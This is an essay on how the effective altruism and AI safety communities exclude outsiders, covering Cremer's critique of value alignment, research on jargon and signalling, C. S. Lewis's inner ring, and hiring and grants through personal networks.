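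The Deschrijver and Ramsey result also matters for remedies. If similarity is enough to produce favoritism, hiding a candidate's EA membership will not stop an interviewer from warming to someone who talks and thinks like them. Deschrijver, quoted in the University of Sydney's *discrimination can arise from individual random differences* (2025), calls any lesson for preventing discrimination highly speculative at this stage. The statement also cites earlier evidence that people discriminate over disagreements about values, which are closer to EA's case than a coin toss.

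### The argument against value alignment

In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had known the movement from the inside since 2015, argued that selecting people for agreement would damage EA in the long run. Cremer (2020), in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, does not number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. EA tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. People who agree work together more efficiently, so agreement is useful.
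2. EA organisations therefore look for people who are value-aligned, although nobody has defined the term.
3. People who share values so closely also tend to think alike.
4. Hierarchy and a high regard for intelligence add to the pressure to agree.
5. People who don't fit leave or never join.
6. Those who remain are worse at noticing the group's mistakes.

She concludes that EA will probably make errors it fails to correct, and may end up neither effective nor altruistic. This could happen without bad intentions. Most parts of the process are common elsewhere and often beneficial. She thinks they become dangerous only when combined in a group that hopes to act on behalf of everyone.

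Cremer objects to how much agreement EA wants and how early it wants it, given that nobody yet knows what the best future would look like. She accepts that some agreement saves time, because colleagues would struggle to get much done if they had to keep debating whether the scientific method works. It is also normal to hire for agreement, since a charity that distributes malaria nets will prefer staff who care about malaria.

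One commenter replied that she was taking EA's ambitions too literally. On this view, the longtermist part of the movement is an interest group for future people. It mostly tries to prevent extinction, a goal that nearly every ethical theory supports, and an interest group can reasonably prioritise efficiency. Another commenter described a trade-off between an "emergency mindset", in which people accept being wrong about many things in order to avert a catastrophe in time, and a "reflection mindset", in which they want to get the basic assumptions right first. The interest-group reply works well for a team trying to detect engineered pandemics, but less well for people deciding which problems deserve billions of dollars, because their mistakes about values affect everything they fund.

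The claim that nobody has defined value alignment is the best supported, because it rests on documents rather than Cremer's impressions. She found at least four possible meanings in the movement's public writing: supporting and spreading EA, sharing a worldview, working on the most important problems, and doing whatever has the highest value. A commenter pointed out that one of her sources was written by someone who had already left the community and was a poor guide to it, but her other examples came from better-placed people. Her own impression was that people count as aligned once they have adopted enough of the group's values, methods, diet, donation habits and priorities, though there is no fixed list. They can criticise EA on minor points, but disagreement about central matters looks like misalignment.

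The term can have a harmless meaning, that a person really wants to work out how to do the most good. But another commenter, trying to answer for Cremer, said that for some people it had narrowed over the years to include thinking human extinction the most important issue. *What actually is “value-alignment”?* similarly complains that in practice the phrase refers to a package of philosophical, political and methodological views that EAs regard as orthodox. CEA has since published a short list of the movement's core principles, but an applicant still can't know whether an interviewer who asks about alignment has that list in mind or something narrower.

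Cremer's main numerical evidence for the premise that people who share values think alike was a comparison of surveys of EAs with a survey of professional philosophers. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, deontologists by duties and rules, and virtue ethicists by the character they express.

| Group surveyed | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 23% | 25% | 18% |
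| EAs, 2014 | 69% | 2% | 5% |
| EAs, 2015 | 69% | 3% | 5% |
| EAs, 2017 | 64% | 4% | 5% |
| EAs, 2019 | 81% | 3% | 7% |

These figures are old and not perfectly comparable. A third of the philosophers chose none of the three theories, compared with about 9% of EAs in 2019. But among those who did choose one, about 35% of the philosophers and 89% of the EAs were consequentialists, a difference far too large to result from the answer options.

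The cause is harder to establish. Cremer allows that consequentialism might be correct and that EAs might have been better than philosophers at seeing this. She also offers prior selection, a shared reading list and groupthink as possible explanations. Self-selection seems the most likely explanation for most of the gap. A movement that aims for the best results will attract people who think results are what matters, as one commenter observed, just as a vegetarian society will attract people who object to killing animals. The figures are therefore weak evidence that EA pressures anyone into agreement. They are still evidence that its members are alike in one important respect, and a group can share a blind spot whether its members acquired it before or after joining.

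People who agree on ethics can also still disagree about a lot. *EA Culture and Causes* points out that people who accept the movement's mottos differ over whether animals count and how much evidence a project needs to deserve money. Someone who wants randomised trials and someone content with reasoning from first principles will support different charities. Cremer concedes that there was little data on how similarly EAs think. She based her description of the typical member, with particular clothes, blogs and mannerisms, on the people she had met.

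Cremer's account of hierarchy and intelligence is also personal. She describes a movement in which a few central organisations hand out money and advice, people move between those organisations, and members defer to leaders they consider exceptionally clever. A member who thinks a leader's choice is wrong may have spotted a mistake or may have failed to understand, and people who fear looking slow will keep quiet. Commenters replied that pioneers in machine learning and philosophy inspire awe too. Cremer accepted this and said she had meant that habits which do little harm elsewhere are badly suited to a group with EA's goals, not that EA was abnormal.

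One commenter, a researcher, thought deference was much more common at the edges of the movement and that people closer to the work were more sceptical. If so, leaders may get more criticism from colleagues than Cremer supposed, while newcomers mainly see deference. *EA Culture and Causes* quotes an anonymous member who noticed that when one respected person changes their mind, many others soon follow. The member saw some merit in this, since it is reasonable to learn from a clever person who shares your values, but thought it happened far too often.

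The premise that people leave or never join bears most directly on exclusion but has the least support. Cremer reports that readers of her draft shared her impressions, and that some had left the community or never quite dared to enter it because of them. One commenter had friends who stayed away over the same concerns, and another knew someone who found the movement too intimidating. These accounts show that this happens, but nobody counted the people who left for other reasons, or those who felt out of place and stayed. Some departures are also no loss to anyone, as when a person leaves after discovering that they don't want to compare charities by their results.

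Her model also implies that the group should become more uniform over time, as similar leaders select similar recruits. The evidence she cites on this is mixed. The share of consequentialists rose between 2017 and 2019, but she reports that the surveys found little change in members' gender, ethnicity, age or education. One defender thought that EA had on balance become less prone to these faults and better at correcting its course, but this is also an impression, and no stronger than hers.

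Disagreement among members is only one way a group corrects its errors. A commenter who worked on AI governance argued that trying to influence real governments quickly exposes ignorance and brings EAs into contact with people who don't share their assumptions. Charities that distribute medicines can also learn from trials, even if their staff are alike. Nobody can run a trial on human extinction, so people who work on existential risk depend more on argument, and therefore on having someone nearby who disagrees. This makes Cremer's conclusion that uniform groups correct fewer errors more convincing for longtermist research than for global health, though it also depends partly on how the movement receives its critics.

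Cremer's post is best read as a hypothesis by a well-placed observer. She wrote that she was fairly confident the mechanism exists but did not know how strongly it operates in EA, and she asked for research on how much agreement is useful.

### Dilution and the education of newcomers

People who favor value alignment mainly fear dilution. In a passage that Cremer quotes, CEA warned that a crude version of EA, or less aligned people, might take over the movement and make it harder to concentrate on the problems that matter most. EA first attracted people with the claim that some charities do far more good than others. If it recruited many people who were drawn to the name but didn't want to compare charities, it might become another network of well-meaning people who give to whatever moves them.

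This fear is reasonable even if insiders are no cleverer or better than anyone else. A chess club that admitted a thousand people who preferred poker would soon become a poker club. A commenter on Cremer's post argued that a young community does well to start out uniform, with a few admired figures as reference points, and loosen up later, because a vague community will struggle to attract talent or settle on anything. The commenter thought the time to loosen up had come in the early 2020s, before several more years of growth.

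How much recruiting counts as dilution depends on what the movement is for. In *Effective Altruism: How Big Should the Tent Be?*, Berg observes that EA has generally kept to a small tent. It leaves out people who want to do good but feel no obligation to do the most good, impartially considered. It also leaves out people who want to effectively promote something else they value, such as art or their own community. Someone who wants to fund local theatre as efficiently as possible would dilute the small tent but belong in a larger one, so calling their inclusion dilution doesn't establish which tent is better.

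A related argument is that newcomers need time to learn why the group works as it does. The English essayist G. K. Chesterton advised reformers not to remove a fence until they knew why somebody had put it there. By the same reasoning, most of a newcomer's proposals for EA will probably be bad, because the group has already tried them or has a reason, perhaps unwritten, for doing things differently. As newcomers learn those reasons, their suggestions improve and older members can trust them with more responsibility. People who take this view often think EA has put too much effort into recruiting and too little into acculturation, or teaching newcomers how the group works and why. They want long working relationships between experienced and less experienced members, and they suggest that the teams that seem most insular may simply be the ones that have built such relationships internally.

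The argument for acculturation has a good deal of truth in it, and it applies to any laboratory or law firm. But it sets no point at which a newcomer has learned enough, so a veteran can use it to dismiss anyone who still disagrees. It also leaves out the advantage newcomers have in noticing assumptions that longtime members no longer see. Sensible defenders of acculturation accept that a group should teach its professional standards and leave the rest of a person's life alone. By that standard, a research team may insist that a recruit learn how it estimates probabilities, but it should not care whether the recruit shares its members' eating habits.

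The arguments from dilution and from time support selecting people who understand the work or will learn it, but not preferring people because they already belong. For example, a newcomer who knows a lot about pandemics but has no EA friends does not dilute a pandemic project in any way that matters to it, while an old friend of the founders who has lost interest in evidence might dilute it a great deal.

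### Sharing the project without joining the community

Distinguishing the EA project from the EA community makes much of the dispute easier to understand. Sharing the project means wanting to do the most good, or to achieve some part of that goal, such as reducing the risk of a pandemic. Belonging to the community means knowing its members, going to its events and feeling at home there. People can do one without the other. Some have worked for organisations with EA ties because they believed in the mission, and joined the community only later. Others keep their friends in the community and still go to its parties after their interest in the work has faded.

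*EA Culture and Causes* places groups on a range from those that exist for a purpose, such as a political campaign whose members need not like each other, to those that exist for their people, such as a village whose residents need not agree. It describes both as healthy but suggests that a close community built around an ideology tends to suffer in both respects. People give up some honesty for harmony, and they look for friendship among the same people who judge their competence. A member whose employer, housemates and partner all belong to EA risks a great deal by changing their mind about AI, whereas an algebraic geometer who falls out with colleagues does not usually risk losing their home.

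The author wants opportunities to stop depending on in-group status, and proposes holding fewer general networking events, no longer treating "EA" as an identity, and advertising opportunities directly in universities instead of through EA groups. The author also wants to split the movement, so that people who care about better charities don't have to take an interest in AI.

Community has real advantages, some of which the post grants. Many people want one, and it builds trust, which makes vetting easier. It may also attract capable recruits who would not answer a plain job advertisement. The post replies that people who crave a community tend to be isolated and less emotionally stable, but it admits that this is a hunch, and acting on it would be unkind. *Thoughts on building a community beyond professional affiliation* takes the opposite side, arguing that good community norms may matter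 as much as EA's ideas to whether the movement thrives. People who give away a large part of their income, or spend years on a problem their families find absurd, may well need company to keep going.

A community can provide that company without also being the main route to jobs and grants. An employer can ask applicants what they think of the organisation's goal, how they would pursue it and what would change their mind, and applicants can answer without having attended a conference. Some jobs do require knowing the community itself. Someone who runs EA Global has to know what its attendees want from each other, but someone who tests language models for dangerous abilities doesn't.

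## Insider language and other signals of belonging

Grantmakers and organisers can't see how able or committed a stranger is, so they often judge by how the person talks, what they have read and how they live. Such in-group signals are words, habits, beliefs or sacrifices that others read as evidence of membership. Some are real evidence of a newcomer's ability or commitment, while others mainly show how much time the person has spent with insiders.

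### What jargon does

Jargon is vocabulary that a group uses in place of more widely understood words. It lets people who share it refer precisely to things that would otherwise take a sentence to explain, and it also shows that the speaker belongs to the group.

"Counterfactual impact" is useful shorthand for the difference between what happened and what would have happened anyway. A surgeon who takes a post that an equally good surgeon would otherwise have filled may save many patients and still have little counterfactual impact. People who compare careers or charities need this idea constantly. They often need the "outside view" too, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case itself.

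Posts on the EA Forum often open with an "epistemic status", a line stating how confident the author is in what follows, which helps any reader. Some also mention *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. These references help only people who know the book, mostly by letting them recognise each other.

Rewriting a sentence in plain words is one way to tell whether an insider term conveys technical content or only gives the writer standing in the group. The term is technical if the plain version loses content, and only adds standing if the plain version means the same thing but makes the writer sound less like a member.

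| Insider version | Plain version | What the plain version loses |
|---|---|---|
| "I updated on her argument" | "Her argument changed my mind a little" | Standing |
| "What was the grant's counterfactual impact?" | "What did the grant achieve that wouldn't have happened anyway?" | Brevity |
| "Returns to these projects are heavy-tailed" | "A few of these projects will do far better than the rest" | Some content, since statisticians mean something specific about how common extreme values are |
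| "She is value-aligned" | No agreed version | Impossible to tell |

Whether a writer can drop an insider term without losing meaning depends on how the term is used as well as on the term itself. In conversation, "update" usually just means changing one's mind, but in a probability calculation it refers to the exact step from the probability before the evidence to the probability after it. A term that can't be dropped without losing meaning can still signal belonging, and it still excludes people who haven't learned it. A term's brevity matters to colleagues who use the idea twenty times a day, but hardly at all in an introductory talk.

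### The "native languages" argument

An American member of the effective altruism (EA) movement noticed at university that classmates interrupted and dismissed international students sooner than they did native speakers, even when the native speakers' ideas seemed weaker. The member knew the feeling from going to school in France with halting French, and came to think that people in EA treat those from outside science and mathematics similarly.

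One member argued that EA has a native language drawn from quantitative subjects, and that people from other backgrounds make mistakes when translating their thoughts into it, such as misusing "updating" or "outside view". According to this member, experienced members take these mistakes for a general lack of knowledge or skill and lose interest. Well-placed members often spot promising students in chance conversations, so someone who phrases an idea clumsily can miss out on a mentor, and the movement misses the idea. The member also thought that this affects some students more than others. A mathematics student will probably meet several people who can suggest a course on AI alignment, but a creative writing student may only ever meet one EA who could notice their talent.

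An aerospace engineer replied that EA's quantitative style has been essential to its success. The engineer argued that every field has a way of thinking that suits its problems, as well as customs that arose by accident. If most economists happened to like bagel brunches, for example, losing a brilliant economist who didn't would be a shame, but no reason to change economics. The engineer was happy for EA to be more welcoming but doubted that its core ideas needed to change. Another commenter answered that a movement trying to do the most good can't assume its current tools are the best when it has hardly tried those of other disciplines.

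The engineer is right that comparing charities takes some arithmetic, and an assessor may fairly test for it. But fluency in the jargon is a poor test, because someone can use the term "base rate" and still ignore base rates, and a historian can reason carefully from comparable cases without knowing the term. An assessor who hears a clumsily worded point could restate it in their own terms before judging it.

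No one knows how often assessors make this mistake. The member who proposed the argument relied on impressions and called it a "hand-wavy ramble". Researchers could easily test it by giving assessors the same proposal in two versions, one in EA idiom and one in ordinary English, and comparing their ratings.

Non-native English speakers have to learn the community's dialect as well as English. In a discussion of exclusionary habits such as veganism and frugality, one commenter thought that the writing style on the EA Forum excluded more newcomers than these habits did. Forum writers use Anglo-American idioms, euphemisms and pop culture references, along with terms from rationalism, moral philosophy and alignment research. The commenter attributed this to showing off and to native speakers not noticing how baffling they can be, rather than to any wish to keep people out. The technical terms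 may be easier to learn, since a reader can look up "base rate" but no glossary explains an American joke in a comment thread.

### Experiments on readers and speakers

Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, and three colleagues tested how jargon affects readers. They recruited 650 American adults online and gave each three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. About half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the others read the same information in everyday words. In an example from Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020), the first group read about "motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the second about programming that makes a robot's movements more precise and less shaky. Half of the jargon readers could see a term's definition by moving the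 mouse over it.

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how easy they found a text. Those who read it with jargon gave an average rating of 4.57, and those who read it without jargon gave 5.27, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. Offering definitions made no detectable difference to these ratings. People who found the text harder also resisted its message more, saw more risk in the technologies it described and supported them less.

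Shulman led a second paper on the same participants, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020), which is more directly relevant to exclusion. Jargon weakened readers' identification with the science community, and with it their interest in science and their sense of understanding it. Readers who saw jargon were also more likely to say that they weren't good at science or qualified to discuss it. Shulman thinks that readers take difficult words as a sign that they don't belong, and that explaining the words doesn't undo this.

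The finding about definitions should be interpreted cautiously because participants saw a definition only if they hovered over the term, so some may never have read any, and the researchers didn't measure comprehension directly. In one of Bullock and colleagues' analyses, access to definitions did predict support for the technologies.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public reading about subjects they hadn't chosen. People at an EA reading group have chosen to come, many have technical degrees, and they have months to learn the vocabulary, so one paragraph of jargon will probably discourage them less. The results apply best to people's first contact with the community, such as through a website or an introductory talk. They have little bearing on how researchers should talk to each other, and Shulman considers jargon appropriate among scientists.

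Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky (2020) suspected that people of low standing in a group use more jargon to compensate. *People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes an experiment in which they asked business students to choose between two descriptions of a start-up to enter in a competition. In one, the start-up would "obtain a first mover advantage"; in the other, it would become one of the first companies in its market. Some students were told that their rivals were recent graduates who had already founded companies, and others that their rivals were undergraduates. Of the students who felt junior to their rivals, 41% chose the jargon, compared with 29% of those who felt senior.

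In another experiment, pairs of participants chatted online, and one played an academic who had to explain research. Those who played a researcher from a small community college used more technical terms than those who played a respected researcher from an Ivy League university, although both groups could see plain equivalents. In a further study, participants imagined the same two roles and chose a title for a talk. The low-status group thought more about how the audience would judge them, which could explain their preference for jargon.

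The team ran nine studies, according to Columbia Business School. In the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, authors from lower-ranked universities used more jargon. *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use* (Galinsky, Brown and Anicich, 2024) reports a similar pattern in conference poster titles, both for authors at lower-status institutions and for those who ranked low among their co-authors.

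If this carries over to EA, the heaviest users of jargon will often be anxious newcomers, while well-known researchers can safely speak plainly. Shulman has noticed that graduate students rely on technical language to show that they belong. Woolston, the freelance writer who reported Shulman's remark, also mentions anecdotal evidence that some women in research fear accessible language would harm their careers.

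Using jargon to compensate for low status may not work. Brown told Columbia Business School that people are more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person uses them. In later experiments, Brown found that heavy jargon could make a speaker seem more competent but less warm, and that extremely colloquial language also counted against a speaker. Newcomers therefore have to find a level between the two without guidance.

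The effect on the business students was modest, since most chose the plain version whatever their status. Imagining a low status for a few minutes also differs from spending two years at the edge of a community. The thesis titles are real behaviour, but nobody assigned the students to their universities at random, so something other than status may explain part of the difference. None of the studies involved EA or AI safety. HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Brown now works, concludes that people use less excessive jargon when someone stresses the importance of being understood, and that lesson seems safe to apply here anyway. A grantmaker could ask applicants for a summary that a friend outside the field would understand.

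### When a signal works

In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) analyzed when an employer can learn something about a stranger from a visible trait. He distinguished indices, which are traits applicants can't change, such as race, from signals, which they can acquire, such as education. Acquiring a signal can involve mental strain as well as time and money. A signal is informative only if it is easier to acquire for the people the employer wants than for everyone else. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice about it, and the employer would learn nothing.

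A signal can show a group who is committed only if its benefit outweighs its burden for committed people but not for uncommitted people. Suppose that moving to Berkeley and spending a year of evenings at the right events brings access to jobs and grants. This would signal commitment if that access made the move and the evenings worthwhile only for committed people.

| Person | Cost | Benefit minus cost | Sends the signal? |
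|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, already near a hub | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Uncommitted | 12 | −2 | No |
| Equally committed, far from the hubs | 11 | −1 | No |

If a grantmaker treats travelling to meet the community in person as a sign of commitment, and everyone who makes the trip is committed, the grantmaker will be pleased with the signal. But someone equally committed may stay at home because they would have to get a visa, pay for flights and leave a sick parent. The grantmaker will mistake them for someone uncommitted and screen them out.

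Lowering the cost of the signal can help, up to a point. A travel grant worth 1.5, open to everyone, would reduce the distant person's cost to 9.5 and the uncommitted person's to 10.5. All the committed people would then send the signal, and the uncommitted person still wouldn't. A grant worth 3 would reduce the uncommitted person's cost to 9, so that person would send the signal too, and it would no longer show who is committed.

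Spence's own example shows how a requirement can be higher than necessary. One group of workers produces 1 each and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers skip education if 1 > 2 − *y*, so *y* must be above 1. The more productive workers get it if 2 − *y*/2 > 1, so *y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. The employer learns no more from a requirement of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, but the more productive workers pay 0.95 instead of 0.55 to meet it.

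Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays each worker the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education.

In the model, the requirement can stay higher than necessary. If EA recruiters came to expect two years of volunteering when one was enough, committed applicants would volunteer for the extra year and the recruiters would learn nothing more. The example leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs, which matters a lot to a movement with few good jobs to fill.

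Spence added in a footnote that it may make sense for some groups to stay out of a market, in which case employers never see evidence against their beliefs about those groups. Similarly, a funder who thinks people far from the hubs lack commitment, and so never funds them, won't find out if that belief is wrong.

### Why costly demands can strengthen a group

The economist Laurence Iannaccone used related reasoning to explain why strict churches do well. Members of a congregation share what they produce together, such as singing, company and help in hard times, so a person can enjoy these while contributing little. A church can't easily identify such free-riders, so a strict one asks everyone for something visible and awkward, such as wearing distinctive clothing or giving up certain pleasures. Potential members then have to "participate fully or not at all" (Everyday Sociology Blog, *Strict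 vs. Lax Churches*, 2008). People who only wanted the benefits leave, the rest contribute more, and the church can offer each of them more.

Iannaccone also applied the model to communes, fraternities and political parties, and it fits EA fairly well. A movement that offers grants, conferences and interesting friends will attract some people who want only those things. A pledge to give away 10% of their income is likely to put them off.

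EA can lose useful people when it leaves no room for partial involvement. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes a woman who liked the ideas at an introductory talk but never joined because she felt that she couldn't "half-join" EA. She now works in one of the careers that 80,000 Hours rates highest for direct impact. The post accepts that in AI safety one fully committed person may be worth more than many who are partly engaged. It is less sure about government, where a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered EA's ideas might be worth more than one devoted member.

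Strictness may also suit young groups better than established ones. Dilmaghani (2017), in *Revisiting sacrifice and stigma*, points out that Iannaccone's model doesn't address why older and larger churches tend to become less strict. EA Global has similarly become slightly less strict by requiring less familiarity with the movement from experienced applicants.

### Diet, reading, place and cause

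Members mention several signals besides vocabulary. Their accounts are impressions of what other members notice, and none documents an employer rejecting someone for eating meat. The signals also differ considerably in what an observer could learn from them.

Veganism is easier for people who care about animals, so it is a reasonable signal of that concern, and an animal charity might want to know about it. An AI safety team learns little from it except that the applicant resembles some of the staff. How hard it is to be vegan also depends on things unrelated to ethics, such as allergies, family meals and what the local shops sell. Members also joke about Huel, a powdered meal replacement. It is cheap and anyone can drink it, so by Spence's reasoning it can't separate committed people from others. Spence noted that people can get an education without thinking of it as a signal, and people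 may likewise drink Huel because it is convenient.

Having read *Superintelligence* closely is more useful evidence about an applicant than mentioning it, because a close reader can discuss its arguments, while mentioning the book takes almost no effort. A language model can now also rewrite an application in fluent EA idiom in seconds, which helps people who find it hard to write in English but makes written fluency less informative. An interviewer would learn more by asking what the applicant thinks is wrong with the book.

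Moving to a hub is expensive, and it is the most unequal of these signals. A difficult move is good evidence of commitment, but staying is not evidence that someone lacks it. Moving may also be worthwhile apart from what it signals, since people can learn from colleagues nearby.

Choice of cause has probably lost value as a signal. When most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe concern, researchers who worked on it risked their reputations, so they were presumably sincere. The field now offers good jobs and a lot of respect. In the invented example, raising the benefit from 10 to 13 would make all three people send the signal, so observers could no longer tell them apart. One EA Forum commenter similarly argued that longtermism once had some protection against groupthink, because only fairly weird people would spend their lives on it, but that this protection was fading.

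### Lewis on the inner ring

*The Inner Ring* (Lewis, 1944), a lecture C. S. Lewis gave at King's College London, is about why people want so badly to be insiders. It starts from a scene in *War and Peace* in which a general waits respectfully while a captain chats with a second lieutenant, who realises that the army has a second hierarchy besides the one in its regulations. Lewis thought every school, hospital and business has these unwritten systems, which he called inner rings. Nobody formally admits or expels a member. Slang, nicknames and an allusive way of talking serve as passwords, and some people believe they are in when the others have already pushed them out.

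Lewis considered such rings unavoidable and often innocent, since people need to discuss some things in confidence, and he was glad when colleagues became friends. He worried about the longing to get in, whereas Freeman, in her essay on structureless groups, worried about the power that circles of friends hold. Lewis thought this longing makes decent people do bad things, because a new friend suggests something slightly improper that "we" always do, and they don't want to lose the friend's good opinion by refusing. He also thought the longing never leads to satisfaction. Someone who joins a musical society for the music may end up happily playing in a quartet, but someone who only wants to be in the know will find the circle dull once inside and start looking for another.

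Lewis considered a ring harmful if it existed in order to exclude. A group of musicians may turn people away because their room is small, but a true inner ring needs outsiders, since being inside would otherwise be no fun. Lewis advised his audience to concentrate on their work, so that they would become "sound craftsmen" whom other good craftsmen recognise, and to spend their spare time with people they like.

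Commenters on Katja Grace's *A few thoughts on the inner ring*, a LessWrong post about the lecture, asked how anyone could tell an inner ring from a group of sound craftsmen, since every ring probably believes it selects for competence. One repeated Lewis's test. Another cited American special forces units, which reject about 90% of the soldiers who attend selection and then work together with unusually little hierarchy. The example is a fair objection to any rule that exclusion must be an accident, though these units presumably exclude people for the sake of their missions.

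The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust only in fields with good feedback. Existential-risk research gets little such feedback, so researchers who admire each other's judgement have few ways of checking whether their admiration reflects skill or only membership in the same circle.

### Is there a circle worth joining?

One EA member recognised their own life in Lewis's lecture. They had worked very hard to get a job at an EA organisation, expecting to relax and feel like a proper EA once they had it. When they got the job, they wanted a new role, and then a place in a more exclusive group of decision-makers. They had put friendships with important EAs ahead of other friendships, and had looked down on people who wanted a house or a promotion. The lecture also led them to see jargon less as a trade-off between efficiency and openness to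 newcomers, and more as a way to signal membership. The member admitted that this account was probably too cynical, and that they and other EAs also had plenty of noble motives.

*EA capital allocation is an inner ring* applies C. S. Lewis's lecture "The Inner Ring" to how effective altruism allocates money. The post quotes Lewis at length but leaves readers to work out the details of how this happens in EA. Commenters complained, with some justification, that the post made no argument. One, who was sympathetic to the topic, asked for evidence, a model and a recommendation. The author later regretted parts of the presentation but stood by the basic point.

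The blogger Ozy Brennan, who knows many of the movement's well-known figures, argues in *You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* that no such circle exists. Many members, Brennan included, half believe in a set of high-impact people who attend all the best parties and get jobs through a quick chat with a friend. Brennan instead describes many circles, some of which dislike each other. The leaders of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development, don't go to house parties with Anthropic staff, and neither group overlaps much with GiveWell's leadership. Brennan adds that well-known people who are missing from a party are usually working, or at home playing computer games.

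Brennan also finds that people whom others see as insiders see a further inner circle themselves. People outside the Bay Area regard Brennan as an insider, Brennan regards Anthropic's employees as the insiders, and an Anthropic employee commented that they had looked enviously at the cool table in the company cafeteria. Brennan estimates that the secret circle is about 5% real group and 95% projection of people's insecurities, and suggests that those who want a job would do better to publish good work where employers will read it, while those who want friends should look for people they like.

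Brennan's argument is more persuasive about friendship and prestige than about access. Brennan's best evidence that the circles are open is Lindsey, a schoolteacher who dropped out of college and is close to many of the movement's prominent members. Brennan explains these friendships by saying that people choose friends who live nearby, share their interests and are easy to schedule games with. That shows that the circles don't admit people by rank, but it also means that a researcher in another country can't get in by being good at the work. Brennan accepts that some jobs go only to people with a good reputation in the community, but insists that employers try to choose whoever can do the work best.

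A commenter on Hoffman's *Inner Ring as Adversary* objected that inner rings do offer real benefits, namely capital, strategically valuable information and influence. Lewis's warning applies to someone who wants to be inside a ring for its own sake, whereas an applicant who wants to know which funder is about to open a new programme has an ordinary reason to talk to people who know.

### Belonging and fitting in

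The member who recognised themselves in Lewis also borrowed the distinction between belonging and fitting in from a book by Brené Brown, a popular writer on shame and vulnerability, who had asked some eighth-graders to explain it. Belonging means being accepted as you are, while fitting in means being accepted for being like everyone else. The member had experienced both in EA, but over the years fitting in had become a larger part of their experience.

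One member of the effective altruism (EA) community offered two explanations for why long-standing members drink the same Huel, read the same economics blogs and use the same words. Members may have independently found the same better ways of doing things, or they may copy each other because they want acceptance. Both could be true of the same person. The member suspected that EA encourages copying because it is always ranking people as "promising" or "high-potential", and few people feel secure while others are assessing them. Longtermists may be especially prone to copying because they rarely find out whether their work has helped and so rely on other people's approval to judge it.

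Fitting in can also make people more dependent on the group. A person who loses outside friends by talking like an insider needs EA's approval more, and so has more reason to conform. The more one member asked old friends for their "inside views" (their own reasoning) on when advanced AI will arrive, the less those friends wanted to talk. When the member asked a friend whether EA had made them more annoying, the friend said they had always been kind of annoying. A commenter had never seen this happen. When they met friends from outside EA, they left out the jargon, told funny stories about work, and went hiking or played games.

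One person replied that they didn't understand how to belong to something as large and scattered as EA, though they could see that many people belong to such things, including religions. They belonged to smaller things instead: an employer, the local group in Bristol and a couple of online communities. In all of these, people saw or messaged each other every day, shared memories and made each other laugh.

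## Jobs, grants and introductions through personal networks

Friendships in EA and AI safety can lead to jobs and grants. An employer who wants the best researcher may still hire an acquaintance, because the acquaintance heard about the job early, came recommended and was quick to assess. This can happen even when the group is open to newcomers and nobody has any ill will towards strangers.

### How acquaintance affects access

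Knowing people in the field can help a candidate at four points, the first of which is learning that an opening exists. People sometimes create posts with someone in mind, or mention a planned post informally months before they advertise it. Grants often have no open call. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, its staff find most grantees themselves, and an investigation usually starts when an investigator identifies a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. Investigators will probably not contact a researcher none of them has heard of.

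Someone may then vouch for the candidate, and some employers pay for this. Koehler's *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now* advertised eight positions with public deadlines in May and June 2026, and offered £750 or $1,000 to anyone who introduced a successful candidate the organisation didn't already know about. The bonus therefore rewards finding new people rather than praising familiar ones, although new people still need a friend who reads such posts to introduce them.

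Vetting an acquaintance also takes less work, as Altair found when choosing his team. A former colleague can tell an employer in one message whether someone finishes what they start. To learn this about a stranger, the employer must read their work, call referees and perhaps set a test. Strangers are often assessed through somebody's contacts too. When an academic asked the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for research in an area that none of its managers knew, one manager asked around and found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said that the supposedly new line of research was already common.

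Finally, a friend can get a borderline candidate a second look by explaining an odd CV or asking why they were rejected. The doctoral student who applied to the Alignment Forum got a reply only after a member contacted a moderator. But a recommendation doesn't guarantee acceptance. EA Global rejected the physician the day after a well-connected friend recommended them.

Small advantages at each stage compound. If having friends made a candidate one and a half times as likely to get past each of the four stages, the candidate would be about five times as likely to get past all four. An employer that checked only its final interviews for bias would miss most of this advantage.

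### A complaint from 2022

In 2022 an EA member argued that the movement relied too much on personal connections, noting that many large donors and donation advisers did not take general applications. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. The member also thought that EA organisations depended on an unusually small group of funders, and that people giving and receiving grants were more likely than those in other fields to share friends, homes and employers. They said it was common in EA to live with the person assessing one's grant application, or to work part-time making grants to one's colleagues, which few physicists do.

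The claim about applications was the easiest to check against public documents, and the member corrected it twice within weeks. One fund on the list did take applications, and the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to have started accepting suggestions from employers. The member also named several funders that had always been open to applications. The member had no data comparing EA's funders with those of other fields and no source for the claim about shared homes and jobs. They said they were least confident about this part of the argument, and warned that their experience came mainly from the existential-risk side of the movement.

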